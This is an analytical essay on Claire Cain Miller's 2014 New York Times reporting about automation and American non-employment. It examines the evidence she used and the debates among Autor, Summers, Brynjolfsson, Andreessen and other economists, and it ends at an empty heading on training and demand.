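# Claire Cain Miller's 2014 reporting on smarter robots and struggling American workers

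## What Miller reported in December 2014

The New York Times published Claire Cain Miller's article "As Robots Grow Smarter, American Workers Struggle to Keep Up" on 15 December 2014. Miller asked whether economic growth would still replace the jobs that machines destroyed. New machines had been eliminating particular jobs for two centuries, and economists had come to expect that the growth those machines made possible would create about as many new ones. By 2014, some machines could learn, a smaller share of American adults had work than a decade earlier, and some prominent economists had begun to suspect that the two were connected.

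Miller covered Google, e-commerce and start-ups for the Times's business section before she wrote about technology, work and family for The Upshot, according to WPR's profile *Claire Cain Miller*. The Upshot, the Times's section for data-based reporting, opened in April 2014 with David Leonhardt as its editor.

### The "Nonemployed" series

The article was part of "Nonemployed", a series the Times ran that December. City Economist's *JOBS* (2014), a blog post from the week the series began, reported that its theme was "the Decline of Work". Other articles in the series covered men who had stopped working and women who were leaving their jobs. Miller examined technology as one possible cause of this decline.

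In the series, prime-age adults are those aged 25 to 54, the years in which most people are expected to work. Restricting the figures to this group keeps longer schooling and an aging population from being mistaken for a shortage of jobs. The non-employed are all people who are not working, whether or not they want a job. This group is much wider than the officially unemployed, who must be available for work and have looked for it in the previous four weeks. Someone who gave up looking two years ago is non-employed but no longer counted as unemployed. City Economist traced the formal use of "non-employed" to two University of Chicago economists in 1997.

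Miller reported that 16% of prime-age men were not working, up from 5% in the late 1960s. Among prime-age women the share was 30%, up from 25% in the late 1990s. The comparison for women starts three decades later because their employment rose for most of that time, so starting in the 1960s would have shown a large gain. City Economist argued that until 2000 one could take a relaxed view of the fall in men's employment, since women were going out to work in their place and some men would naturally stay home with children or elderly parents. After 2000 the share of women working fell too, and that explanation could no longer account for the whole decline.

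The men's figure is weaker evidence about learning machines than it seems, because it spans more than four decades and a good part of the fall came before computers could do any of the things Miller described. The decline after 2000, which affected both sexes, fits her argument better.

### Machines and missing jobs

Miller opened with three machines that were already in use. A hospital in Seattle had begun using a machine to give patients sedatives. A hotel in Silicon Valley had a robot that carried items to guests' rooms. The Los Angeles Times had published an earthquake report written by an algorithm. In *Big Idea of 2014*, an article for the American science program Nova, De Chant also highlighted the hotel robot, a bellhop called Botlr at the Aloft Hotel in Cupertino, along with the machines that moved goods around Amazon's warehouses.

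Miller's examples came from a hospital, a hotel and a newsroom, which employ people for service and knowledge. People were already used to automation in factories and clerical offices, and Miller took its arrival in these other workplaces as a sign that "this time may really be different". The machines did not all work alone, though; doctors stayed on standby while the sedation machine ran.

Miller then reported that the share of adults with jobs was well below its level ten years earlier, even after the recovery from the recession that began in December 2007. Digital technology had spread into most of daily life over roughly the same years. Economists had long held that technology creates as many jobs as it destroys, but she reported that many were no longer sure.

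The link between the technology and the missing jobs rested on timing, but it can be tested using labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. If an economy produces the same output with 90 workers instead of 100, each working the same hours, its labor productivity rises by about 11%. So if machines were replacing workers on a large scale and output was not falling, national labor productivity should have risen.

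Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), raised this objection the next day in CEPR's *If Workers are Struggling to Keep Pace With Robots* (2014). Productivity had grown by less than 1.5% a year over the previous decade, compared with 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, when unemployment was low and most people's wages rose fast. Baker thought the more obvious cause of the missing jobs was a loss of demand after the housing bubble collapsed. He also pointed to the trade deficit, which he said reduced demand by more than $500 billion a year, or about 3% of GDP. He found it odd to worry about a lack of jobs while the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise interest rates, which slows hiring.

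Baker was not a neutral reader. He summarized the article as saying that robots were rapidly replacing workers, a much stronger claim than any Miller made. But his objection does not depend on that summary. Miller discussed the spread of digital technology alongside the fall in employment without measuring how much work machines had taken over, and the most obvious measure suggested that they had not taken over much.

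### Learning machines and slower-growing skills

Miller's central claim was about two interacting trends. Machines had become able to learn, whereas earlier ones could only follow programmers' instructions. Meanwhile, American workers were gaining skills more slowly than they once had, and more slowly than workers in many other countries.

Miller used self-driving vehicles to show why the combination matters. They could put truck and taxi drivers out of work, but they could also let people spend their driving hours on something more valuable and earn more. For that to happen, drivers need the skills for other work. On this view, a machine's effect on employment depends partly on the skills of the people whose tasks it takes over, so a country whose workforce is slow to gain skills will get more of the harm and less of the benefit.

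Miller's evidence on skills came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. She described Americans aged 55 to 64 as among the most skilled in the world, and younger Americans as closer to the average for rich countries. The OECD had tested about 166,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 24 countries and regions, mostly between August 2011 and March 2012. Interviewers visited them at home and gave them tasks in reading, numeracy and, in most countries, solving problems with a computer. These tests are better evidence of skill than a count of degrees because they measure what people can do.

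The published results support the contrast between generations but are less favorable to the older one. According to OECD's *Skilled for Life?* (2013), Americans aged 55 to 65 scored around the average for their age group in numeracy, while those aged 16 to 24 ranked last among the participating countries. In *Time for the U.S. to Reskill?*, a commentary on the same survey, the OECD analyst Kis found the lack of improvement more worrying than the low scores themselves. Kis noted that young American adults had much the same basic skills as their elders, while young Poles, for example, had overtaken young Americans.

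The OECD (2014) reported in September that 43% of Americans aged 25 to 64 had a college-level qualification, the fifth-largest share among its members, but that the rate had risen by only 7% since 2000, compared with an average of 11%. Young Americans were also less skilled than their degrees suggested. The United States ranked much higher for the share of 25-to-34-year-olds with a degree than for that age group's literacy or numeracy.

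These results support Miller's comparison with other countries rather well. Korea stands out because its 55-to-65-year-olds were among the three weakest groups of that age, while its 16-to-24-year-olds came second only to Japan's. The comparison with America's own past is harder to make from a single survey. The OECD cautioned that it had tested different generations at one time, not followed the same people through life. Skills peak at around age 30 and then decline, and migration changes the make-up of the population. The OECD also noted that young Americans were not necessarily less skilled than their elders had been at the same age, since other countries may have improved faster.

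U.S. scores later fell, according to NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024). In 2023 the average American numeracy score was 249, down from 257 in 2012 and well below the international average of 263. The average literacy score was 258, 12 points lower than in 2017.

### What the non-employed told the pollsters

Miller also had a poll on how people without work saw the matter, which The Times and CBS News had commissioned with the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research organization. Between 11 and 25 November 2014, interviewers called 1,002 people aged 25 to 54 who had no full-time or part-time job, on landlines and cell phones, in English and Spanish. The survey firm had reached almost half of them in an earlier poll and knew they were out of work. It weighted the answers to match the non-employed population, and the margin of sampling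 error for the whole sample was plus or minus 4 percentage points.

Only 24% of the group called themselves unemployed. Another 34% had a disability that ruled out any work for at least six months, 26% called themselves homemakers, and most of the rest were students or retired. Two-thirds of the group were women, and only 57% wanted a job at the time.

Miller wrote that 37% of non-employed people who wanted a job named technology as a reason they did not have one. Among all the non-employed, 30% called it a major or minor reason. Technology ranked sixth among the eight reasons the pollsters offered.

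| Major or minor reason for not working | All non-employed | Homemakers, able to work | Unemployed, able to work | Disabled, unable to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family responsibilities | 53% | 84% | 52% | 37% |
| Poor health or disability | 51% | 22% | 32% | 96% |
| Lack of good jobs | 48% | 41% | 66% | 45% |
| Too little education or skill for the jobs on offer | 38% | 29% | 42% | 38% |
| No need for the income | 38% | 50% | 35% | 34% |
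| Technology replacing jobs | 30% | 23% | 35% | 34% |
| Jobs moving abroad | 26% | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 22% | 15% | 28% | 26% |

The figure depends on which group is counted. If the 37% also combines major and minor reasons, then roughly a fifth of the people who did not want a job blamed technology too. That is a little strange, and it suggests that many respondents were agreeing with a general claim about the economy. People could name as many reasons as they liked, and the percentages in the first column add up to 306, or about three reasons each, so most of the 30% who named technology did not offer it as the whole explanation.

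Miller's choice is defensible, since someone who does not want a job has not clearly lost one to a machine. But a reader who saw only the 37% figure would not learn that family, health and a shortage of good jobs all ranked well ahead of technology. Even among the unemployed who were able to work, 35% cited technology and 66% cited a lack of good jobs.

A poll like this also can't measure how many jobs machines had taken, because people don't always know why they are out of work. Someone who never gets an interview because a firm automated the position years ago will probably say that there are no good jobs. Others may blame technology for a loss that had more to do with the recession. The poll is good evidence that many people felt threatened, and Miller used it mainly to show that.

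### Miller's own position

Miller gave no verdict on whether "this time may really be different", though her headline and opening paragraphs leaned towards that view. She went through occupations that looked vulnerable to automation, from telemarketers to pilots, and gave prominence to two worried economists, Lawrence Summers and Erik Brynjolfsson. But she also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who expected new kinds of work to appear as they always had, and cited a University of Chicago poll of economists. She called the uncertainty vast, including among the people who build and study the technology.

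Miller discussed remedies only briefly. Better skills are the remedy most closely tied to her argument, because the hopeful version of the self-driving example depends on them. Brynjolfsson warned more generally that more wealth and less need to work should be good news, but that a good result was not guaranteed if society left the process to run by itself.

Miller quoted David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only on abilities that machines lack, such as common sense and creativity. She did not mention job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid work grows while the share of jobs in the middle shrinks. Autor's research on it was well known, and Miller had reported on it herself that July in "Technology, Aided by Recession, Is Polarizing the Work World", which MIT News listed for its mention of his work. The December article therefore focused mainly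 on how many jobs there would be, and left out the best-documented effect computers had already had on the American job market, which was to change the kinds of jobs available.

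## David Autor's research on routine work and the shrinking middle

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) explained how computers had changed the kinds of jobs Americans do. He wrote the paper for a Federal Reserve symposium that August, four months before Miller's article. Autor treats a job as a set of tasks, and a computer seldom takes over all of them.

A hotel might employ a bookkeeper, a manager and a cleaner. The bookkeeper records payments, reconciles accounts and occasionally calls a supplier about a confusing bill. The manager uses the bookkeeper's figures to decide whether to raise prices or hire someone. The cleaner tidies rooms that guests have left in unpredictable states.

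Most of the bookkeeper's work is routine in the sense that Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used in a 2003 paper, meaning that it follows a complete set of rules that a programmer can write out. Cleaning rooms may well be duller than keeping accounts, but it isn't routine in this sense because nobody can specify every step. In the paper, Autor and his coauthors called tasks like the cleaner's "manual" because these tasks require people to adapt to their surroundings and recognize what they see. They called the manager's tasks "abstract" because those depend on problem-solving, intuition and persuasion.

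Autor named the obstacle to automating these other tasks Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A conventional program is a list of instructions, so the programmer must first understand every step. Programmers can do that for a payroll, but not for breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph, though many people do both easily.

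Meanwhile, computers made the routine part of work far cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, mostly after 1980. A hotel chain that once needed four bookkeepers might now buy software and keep one. Of the other three, one may train for a job like managing a hotel, another may take work like cleaning rooms, and the third may stop working.

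Jobs at the two ends grow for different reasons. Cheap information makes managers and professionals more productive, and customers have wanted more of what they produce. As people's incomes rise, they buy more restaurant meals, hotel stays and home care, which machines mostly cannot provide. The result is job polarization, a term Maarten Goos and Alan Manning introduced in a 2003 paper on Britain.

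### The middle from 1979 to 2012

Autor used census data to sort American employment outside farming into ten groups of occupations. Four of them made up the middle: sales, office and administrative work, skilled production and repair, and machine operation and laboring. Their combined share of employment fell from 60% in 1979 to 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012.

The number of people in these middle occupations rose in almost every period up to 2007, but more slowly than total employment, so their share shrank. From 2007 to 2012 the number fell by between 5% and 15% in each group. Service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care held a flat share of employment from 1959 to 1979, then grew quickly.

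Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons found the same pattern in Europe, where middle-paid occupations lost share in all 16 countries they studied between 1993 and 2010, by 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. A purely American cause, such as the decline of American unions, could not explain that. But besides computers, these countries also had trade and offshoring in common. Autor acknowledged that these mattered too, and that their effects are hard to separate from those of computers, since better communications made it easier for firms to run production abroad.

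### Recessions and the loss of routine jobs

Miller's July article, *Technology, Aided by Recession, Is Polarizing the Work World* (2014), examined who had lost these jobs and when. It reported a study by Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, which used the Current Population Survey from 1976 to 2012. Because the survey interviews each household for four months in a row, the researchers could follow people from month to month. They classified everyone by whether they had a job, were looking for one or were outside the labor force, and by type of occupation where known. They calculated how often people moved between these groups.

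The share of people aged 16 to 75 with routine jobs fell by a quarter, from 36.1% at its peak to 27.0% at the end of 2012. If unemployed people had kept finding routine jobs at the old monthly rate, and every other rate had changed as it really did, the decline would have been 37% smaller. Three changes together explained nearly two-thirds of the decline: unemployed people found routine jobs less often, people outside the labor force took them less often, and people in routine jobs left the labor force more often. This is a better-documented connection between machines and missing workers than the timing Miller relied on in her later "Nonemployed" article.

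Recessions sped up the loss of routine jobs. Miller suggested that bosses are reluctant to replace employees with computers in good times, and that a recession gives them a motive. Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the job losses in routine occupations came in downturns, while Cortes and colleagues concluded that what happened in expansions mattered most for the 30-year decline. Both findings can be true because losing a job in a recession had always meant a bad year or two for a bookkeeper, but employers stopped hiring enough people back when the economy recovered.

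Miller reported that the young, the less educated and men were the most vulnerable. Henry Siu, one of the researchers, told her that women who might once have taken middle-paid routine jobs tended to move up to better-paid ones, while men were more likely to go from blue-collar work to no work. This pattern fits factory and construction work better than office work. Cortes and colleagues found that unemployed people's chances of moving into routine office and sales jobs fell especially sharply for women, prime-age adults and the better educated.

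Miller also attributed these shifts to technology, which goes beyond what the study measured. The study separated changes in the make-up of the population from changes in people's chances of getting or keeping routine work, and found that the second mattered much more. The argument that computers reduced those chances rests on research into tasks by Autor and others.

### Why Autor did not predict the end of work

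A machine that takes over some of a worker's tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose a hotel sets its prices well only if its figures are right and its manager's judgment is sound. If the figures are right half the time, a manager whose judgment goes from being sound 80% of the time to 90% raises the share of good decisions from 40% to 45%. If software makes the figures right every time, the same improvement raises that share from 80% to 90%, which is twice the gain. Autor drew this idea from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, in which the failure of any one step ruins the product.

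Whether the worker gains also depends on demand and on how many other people can do the job. The manager is well placed because computers improve the information that managers use, customers have wanted more of what professionals and managers provide, and many professions take five to ten years to enter. A bookkeeper who only records payments loses. The cleaner gains much less than the manager because software hardly changes how many rooms one person can clean, and almost anyone who has lost a job elsewhere can apply for the work, which holds down pay.

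People may also find work in industries that barely exist yet. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and Autor doubted that farmers in 1900 could have foreseen how many people would later work in health care, finance or consumer electronics. This precedent cannot show that the next technology will have similar effects, but it helps explain his complaint that journalists and expert commentators overstate how far machines replace workers. The jobs that machines take are easier to identify than the work they make more valuable. Miller's self-driving example allowed for such gains, but she presented most of the occupations she discussed only as candidates for replacement.

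Autor predicted that polarization would not continue indefinitely. He expected many middle-skill jobs to survive because they combine routine and human tasks that an employer cannot separate without lowering quality. He gave the example of a software helpline where the computer looks up known faults and the staff only read from the screen and make polite conversation, leaving the customer's problem unsolved. Medical technicians, electricians and plumbers need both technical knowledge and the flexibility to apply it to each case.

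He also doubted that computers had caused the weak job market after 2000. If firms had begun replacing workers much faster, they should have been buying more equipment and software. Instead, investment in information technology fell from almost 5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in early 2014. This supports the same conclusion as Dean Baker's objection about slow productivity growth. Autor suspected that the causes were the collapse of the dot-com and housing bubbles and the surge in Chinese imports after 2001.

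### The dispute over wages

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a research group focused on low- and middle-income workers, think that polarization explains very little about pay. They argue in *The zombie robot argument lurches on* that wage inequality has grown overwhelmingly between people in the same occupation. If some managers' pay rises much faster than other managers', a shift of jobs from bookkeeping to management cannot be the main reason. The timing also fits a technological explanation poorly, because investment and productivity grew rapidly in the late 1990s, when pay rose across the board, and slowed after 2002, when pay stagnated.

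The Economic Policy Institute blames policy instead, including weaker unions and governments' tolerance of unemployment. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer extended the argument to AI in the institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024).

Autor had already responded to an earlier version, a 2013 paper by Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt. He defended the evidence on employment, arguing that their corrections for changes in the official occupation codes had produced odd results and that workers without degrees had clearly moved from routine jobs into services. He conceded much more on wages. Service employment had grown faster after 2000 while service pay fell, probably because people who could no longer get routine jobs were competing for the work. He left readers to judge whether the shift between occupations helped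 to explain inequality.

EPI has the stronger argument about wages overall, but its claim that there was no polarization in the 2000s is harder to settle. Autor's figures show almost no relative employment growth in the best-paid fifth of occupations between 1999 and 2007, so growth was concentrated at the bottom. But middle-paid occupations were still losing share of employment, and a bookkeeper who had to become a cleaner was worse off regardless of inequality among managers.

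The Economic Policy Institute also criticized Miller directly. In 2017 she wrote that research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added to the evidence that automation was a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade. The institute pointed out that, by the researchers' own estimate, trade with China had displaced three times as many jobs as robots had.

### Polarization after 2012

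Polarization did stop. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, grouped occupations by average pay and followed their shares of employment. Between 2000 and 2010, the shares of low-paid and high-paid occupations both grew strongly. Their results for high-paid occupations were more favorable than Autor's, perhaps because they used broader groups and a different end date. Polarization weakened from 2010 to 2016 and then disappeared. From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points, and high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. Lawrence Summers was also one of the worried economists in Miller's December article.

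Autor correctly predicted that polarization would end, but he expected part of the middle to hold. Instead, the middle kept shrinking and the bottom stopped growing.

The figures roughly cover all three hotel workers. Financial, billing and information-processing clerks fell from 2% of jobs in 1990 to 1.1% in 2024, and secretaries, typists and similar workers fell from 5.8% to 2.2%. Cleaning and other low-paid service work stopped growing as a share of jobs in the early 2010s. The economy had about 4 million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, though Deming and colleagues noted that employers had probably just retitled some supervisors.

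Deming and colleagues gave more weight to rising wages for low-paid workers and a tight labor market than to machines in explaining the change at the bottom. The pandemic then cut employment in restaurants and personal care. Chatbots can't explain the change either, because it began in 2016 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence that technology was a cause is clearest in retail sales, where employment fell while output per hour grew by 4% to 5% a year. The 25% fall over a decade reported in the paper's summary is the fall in retail sales' share of all jobs, from 7.5% to 5.7%. The number of retail sales jobs fell by less because total employment was growing.

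Deming and colleagues also measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing by adding up the size of the change in every group's share, whether it was a gain or a loss. By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880. Deming said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025) that things seemed to have changed quite a lot from 2019 onward. The total for 2010 to 2022 was higher than for any decade since the 1970s, partly because it covers twelve years rather than ten.

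### Machines that learn from examples

In Autor's mechanism, programmers can automate a task only if they can state its rules, but machine learning removes that requirement. His example was recognizing a chair. A programmer could define a chair as an object with legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no legs or no back, and a looser definition lets in tables. With machine learning, people instead supply many pictures and label the chairs. The program adjusts a statistical model until the model's guesses match the labels, then applies it to new pictures.

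In 2014, computers recognized objects unevenly. Autor noted that a toilet and a traffic cone both look somewhat like chairs, and that distinguishing them from chairs may require reasoning about what an object is for. Some computer scientists expected more data and computing power to solve the problem, while others thought machines would be right on average but miss the important exceptions.

He also pointed out that engineers often avoided Polanyi's paradox by simplifying the machine's surroundings. Amazon's warehouse robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to people, who still picked out the goods. Google's self-driving car relied on detailed maps prepared by hand, and signaled for its human operator when the road did not match them. The hotel robot in Miller's article, which traveled along corridors, probably relied partly on the same method. So some of the machines that made 2014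 seem different were weaker evidence of learning than they appeared to be.

In her December article, Miller attributed to Autor the view that machines would probably never replicate common sense, adaptability and creativity. Autor was more cautious in his paper, where he called the obstacles "immense" but left open whether machines would overcome them in the long run. The article's prediction has since proved wrong for at least some kinds of creativity. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Finding such proofs seems to take more than following known rules.

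Machines also made progress on adaptability. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. That December the company's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power.

A computer can check a proof or the answer to a puzzle, but much professional work is harder to check. Experienced researchers, for example, often recognize a good analysis without being able to say exactly what makes it good. It is hard to train a machine to meet a standard that nobody can write down, so Polanyi's paradox may persist in a new form.

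This matters most for the manager, who gained from computers by doing work they could not do. Deming and colleagues expected AI to make business plans and computer code cheap, and to make analysis, decision-making and settling disagreements between coworkers more valuable. If machines learn to do those things too, the manager's position will be much closer to that of the bookkeeper, whose work computers could already do.

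## Does technology destroy more jobs than it creates? The arguments in 2014

Autor's research explains which jobs computers took over, but not whether the economy would keep creating enough others. The people Miller quoted disagreed about that. Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, no longer believed that automation would always create new jobs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped invent the web browser, thought it would keep creating them.

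### Summers's model of machines that do people's work

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, a 2013 lecture in honor of the economist Martin Feldstein, Summers (2014) explained why he had come to doubt economists' usual answer to fears that automation destroys jobs. When he was a student in the early 1970s, he learned that one side of the debate, called Luddites after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, thought the jobs would run out. Economists replied that when an economy produces more, people have more income and buy more, which creates work. Summers agreed with the economists until a few years before the lecture, when he plotted the share of prime-age men without work and found that it had been rising for decades, even after he allowed for recessions.

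Economists often write an economy's output as Y = F(K, L). Y is output, K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the labor people supply, and F is the rule that turns capital and labor into output. In this standard version more capital raises wages, because each worker has more equipment to work with. Summers instead supposed that some capital can do exactly what a worker does:

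Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

Here β is the fraction of capital that businesses use as ordinary equipment. The rest, (1 − β)K, replaces workers, and each unit of it can do the work of λ units of labor. The second term inside the brackets is therefore all the labor in the economy, human and mechanical. Businesses move capital into workers' tasks until it earns the same there as in ordinary use.

Suppose F is the square root of the product of its two terms, and the economy has 100 units of capital and 100 workers. If λ is 1, businesses gain nothing by using capital to replace workers, and output is 100. When employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is 0.50. Workers together earn 50, or half of output.

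Now suppose better machines raise λ to 2. Businesses move a quarter of their capital into workers' tasks, where 25 units do the work of 50 people. That leaves 75 units of ordinary capital and 150 units of labor, so output rises to about 106. But the wage falls to about 0.35, because labor has become more plentiful and ordinary capital scarcer. Workers' share of output drops from a half to a third.

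Further investment does not raise the wage when machines can replace people, as the last two rows below show. Doubling the capital stock would raise the wage to 0.71 without such machines, but with them the wage stays at 0.35 and the owners of capital receive all the extra output.

| Capital | λ | Capital replacing workers | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
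| 100 | 2 | 25 | 106 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 141 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 75 | 177 | 0.35 | 20% |

All 100 people in this example keep their jobs but earn less. Employment falls only if some of them stop working when pay drops, perhaps because they can live on a disability benefit or a spouse's income. Summers expected some people to do this, and he warned that some kinds of workers might become unable to earn enough to live on.

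Summers called all this a metaphor and hesitated to call it a model. It was appealing because it simultaneously reproduced several things he saw in the American economy, including rising output, pressure on wages and a growing share of income going to profits. But this match is fairly weak evidence that machines were the cause, since weaker unions or less competition between firms could also have moved income from wages to profits.

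### Brynjolfsson's "great decoupling"

Erik Brynjolfsson, then an economist at MIT, went further than Summers in blaming technology for job losses that had already happened. He and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee wrote the 2014 bestseller *The Second Machine Age*. They believed that technology had been destroying jobs faster than it created them, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013).

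Brynjolfsson's main evidence was a chart of American productivity and total employment. The two rose together for decades after the Second World War. After 2000, productivity kept rising while employment stalled, and by 2011 a large gap had opened. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling". In a conference abstract, *The Great Decoupling*, Brynjolfsson (2014) added that median wages had stagnated and that a smaller share of the population had jobs.

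He thought people who celebrated innovation and those who worried about stagnant incomes were both right about the facts. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The Great Decoupling*, he explained that technology can make a country richer while leaving even a majority of its people worse off. In *The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) divided the winners from the losers in three ways: skilled workers gain more than unskilled ones, owners of capital more than workers, and a few superstars more than everyone else. For example, the inventor of a tax-preparation program might make a fortune while many accountants lose their work.

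These are good reasons to think that technology could harm many workers, but the chart is weak evidence that it had done so. Lines that rise together for 50 years may not have a common cause, and trade or the financial crises could also have held employment down after 2000. Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that nobody really knew the cause, and he doubted that technology could change so many industries quickly enough to be responsible.

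The date of the break also depends on the measure of productivity. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used output per hour, which rises when workers get more equipment as well as when technology improves. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines* instead used total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital together. It found that the break came around 1980, too early for most of the machines in the book to have caused it.

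### Andreessen's argument from history

Andreessen thought that fears of mass unemployment rested on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. In a series of tweets, Andreessen (2014) argued that there is always more to do because human wants have no limit, an idea he credited to the economist Milton Friedman. He thought 200 years of history confirmed this.

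He explained the mechanism more fully in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) summarized. Suppose software makes hotels cheaper to run. Competition lowers the price of a room, and guests spend what they save on other things, perhaps restaurant meals or a service that no one had thought of before. The businesses that provide those things then hire people. They may not hire the bookkeeper who lost a job at the hotel, but the total number of jobs can recover.

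Andreessen also argued that to think this time was different, someone would have to believe either that people would stop having new wants or that most people would be unable to learn the work that met them. He reported that an economist friend took the second view, comparing most people to horses, which had only their physical labor to offer. Andreessen rejected the comparison but did not deny that workers would lose jobs, and he recommended education, free markets and a vigorous safety net to help them.

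Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who has studied several centuries of technological change, told MIT Technology Review that there was no historical pattern of it reducing the number of jobs over a long period. But he thought it was "genuinely a question" whether this would hold for digital technology.

Summers's model is a third possibility that Andreessen left out. It has no fixed amount of work, output grows, and wants are unlimited, but wages still fall because machines can do the additional work too. Unlimited wants guarantee demand for goods and services, but not well-paid work unless people remain better than machines at providing enough of them. In the example with λ at 2, workers have about 35 to spend instead of 50, while the owners of capital have about 71 instead of 50, so most of the new spending depends on what the owners want.

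In his July essay *The Economic Challenge of the Future*, Summers (2014) also doubted that the move from farms to factories was a good guide to the effects of software. He argued that software would change more of the economy than farm machinery had, and faster. Former farmworkers could go into manufacturing or services, but now more sectors were losing jobs than creating them. The new jobs also might not last. The videocassette recorder threatened cinemas but created many jobs at the rental chain Blockbuster, and later technology destroyed those jobs.

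The Blockbuster example is persuasive, but the number of shrinking sectors is weak evidence about the total number of jobs, because a few large sectors can employ everyone who leaves many small ones. Summers's own lecture included a government projection that health care and social assistance would add by far the most jobs over the next decade.

Andreessen's side has not changed its view. In May 2026 David George, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, published a rebuttal of forecasts that AI would cause mass job losses, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*.

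### The Chicago poll of economists

Miller cited a University of Chicago poll from February 2014 as a sign that economists were becoming less confident. The university had asked 45 leading economists about two statements, and the Kent Clark Center's *Robots* lists every vote. Thirty-four of them (76%) agreed with the first, that automation "has not historically reduced employment in the United States". Only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed. Three were uncertain, and the rest had no opinion or did not answer. Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago commented that if automation did reduce employment, almost nobody would still be working after two centuries of it.

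The second statement was that information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated over the past decade "despite rising productivity". Fifteen economists agreed (33%), nine disagreed (20%) and 13 were uncertain (29%).

Fewer of the economists agreed with the second statement, and Miller described the group as "less sanguine" about the recent past. But the second statement is about wages and the first is about jobs, so the lower agreement does not show that economists had begun to doubt the first. Of the 15 who blamed technology for stagnant wages, 14 also agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment. Autor, one of the 14, commented that automation could reduce employment temporarily but not in the long run, and that technology and trade were probably the two largest causes of stagnant wages.

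The university did not ask about employment over the past decade, which was the subject of Miller's article. The poll is better evidence that economists disagreed about wages. Several who rejected the second statement thought other causes mattered too much for technology to be central. Janet Currie of Princeton, for example, suggested that rising health care costs might be more important for the median worker.

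### The productivity puzzle

Brynjolfsson said that productivity was at record levels, while Dean Baker pointed out in his reply to Miller for CEPR that it was growing slowly. Both were right, because productivity reaches a record in most years even when it grows slowly. But the slow growth is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's account, since a sudden wave of job-replacing machines should have made productivity grow faster. At 1.5% a year, output per hour rises by 16% in a decade, about half as much as at the 2.8% of the postwar years.

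In his 2013 lecture, Summers had noticed that some pessimists feared machines would displace nearly everyone while others feared productivity would stop growing, two outcomes that seemed incompatible. He suggested that fast progress in an industry eventually makes it less important. Candle-making was a major occupation in the 1800s, but light is now so cheap that producing it employs few people, and further progress would hardly affect the economy. Between the early 1980s and September 2012, the official price index for televisions fell from 100 to 5, while the index for college tuition rose from 100 to 706. As people spend more on education and health care, where productivity grows slowly, national productivity growth slows too.

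This helps explain a slowdown after an industry has shed most of its workers, but not one while they are leaving, when output per worker should be rising.

Summers, Autor and Brynjolfsson discussed the puzzle in Washington on 19 February 2015, at a forum of the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. Summers (2015), in *The Future of Work*, said that technology should produce a "renaissance" of productivity whether it helped workers or replaced them, but that the statistics for the past dozen years were "dismal". He said he had not heard anyone reconcile the two.

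Autor doubted that the economy was changing as fast as Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015), Autor noted that the extra pay for a college education had stopped growing about ten years earlier, that highly skilled workers were moving into less skilled jobs, and that much of the job growth was in services that required little education. If machines were rapidly making skill more valuable, the first two trends should have gone the other way. He also repeated his argument that machines can make people's remaining tasks more valuable.

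Equitable Growth's *The future of work in the second machine age* concluded that the optimists and pessimists were both wrong, because both expected a surge in productivity that had not happened. It blamed policies and business practices that favored owners and managers over workers. Blaming these goes beyond the evidence, because slow productivity growth is evidence against rapid technological change but doesn't show which other cause was responsible.

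### Training, demand and Summers's later statements

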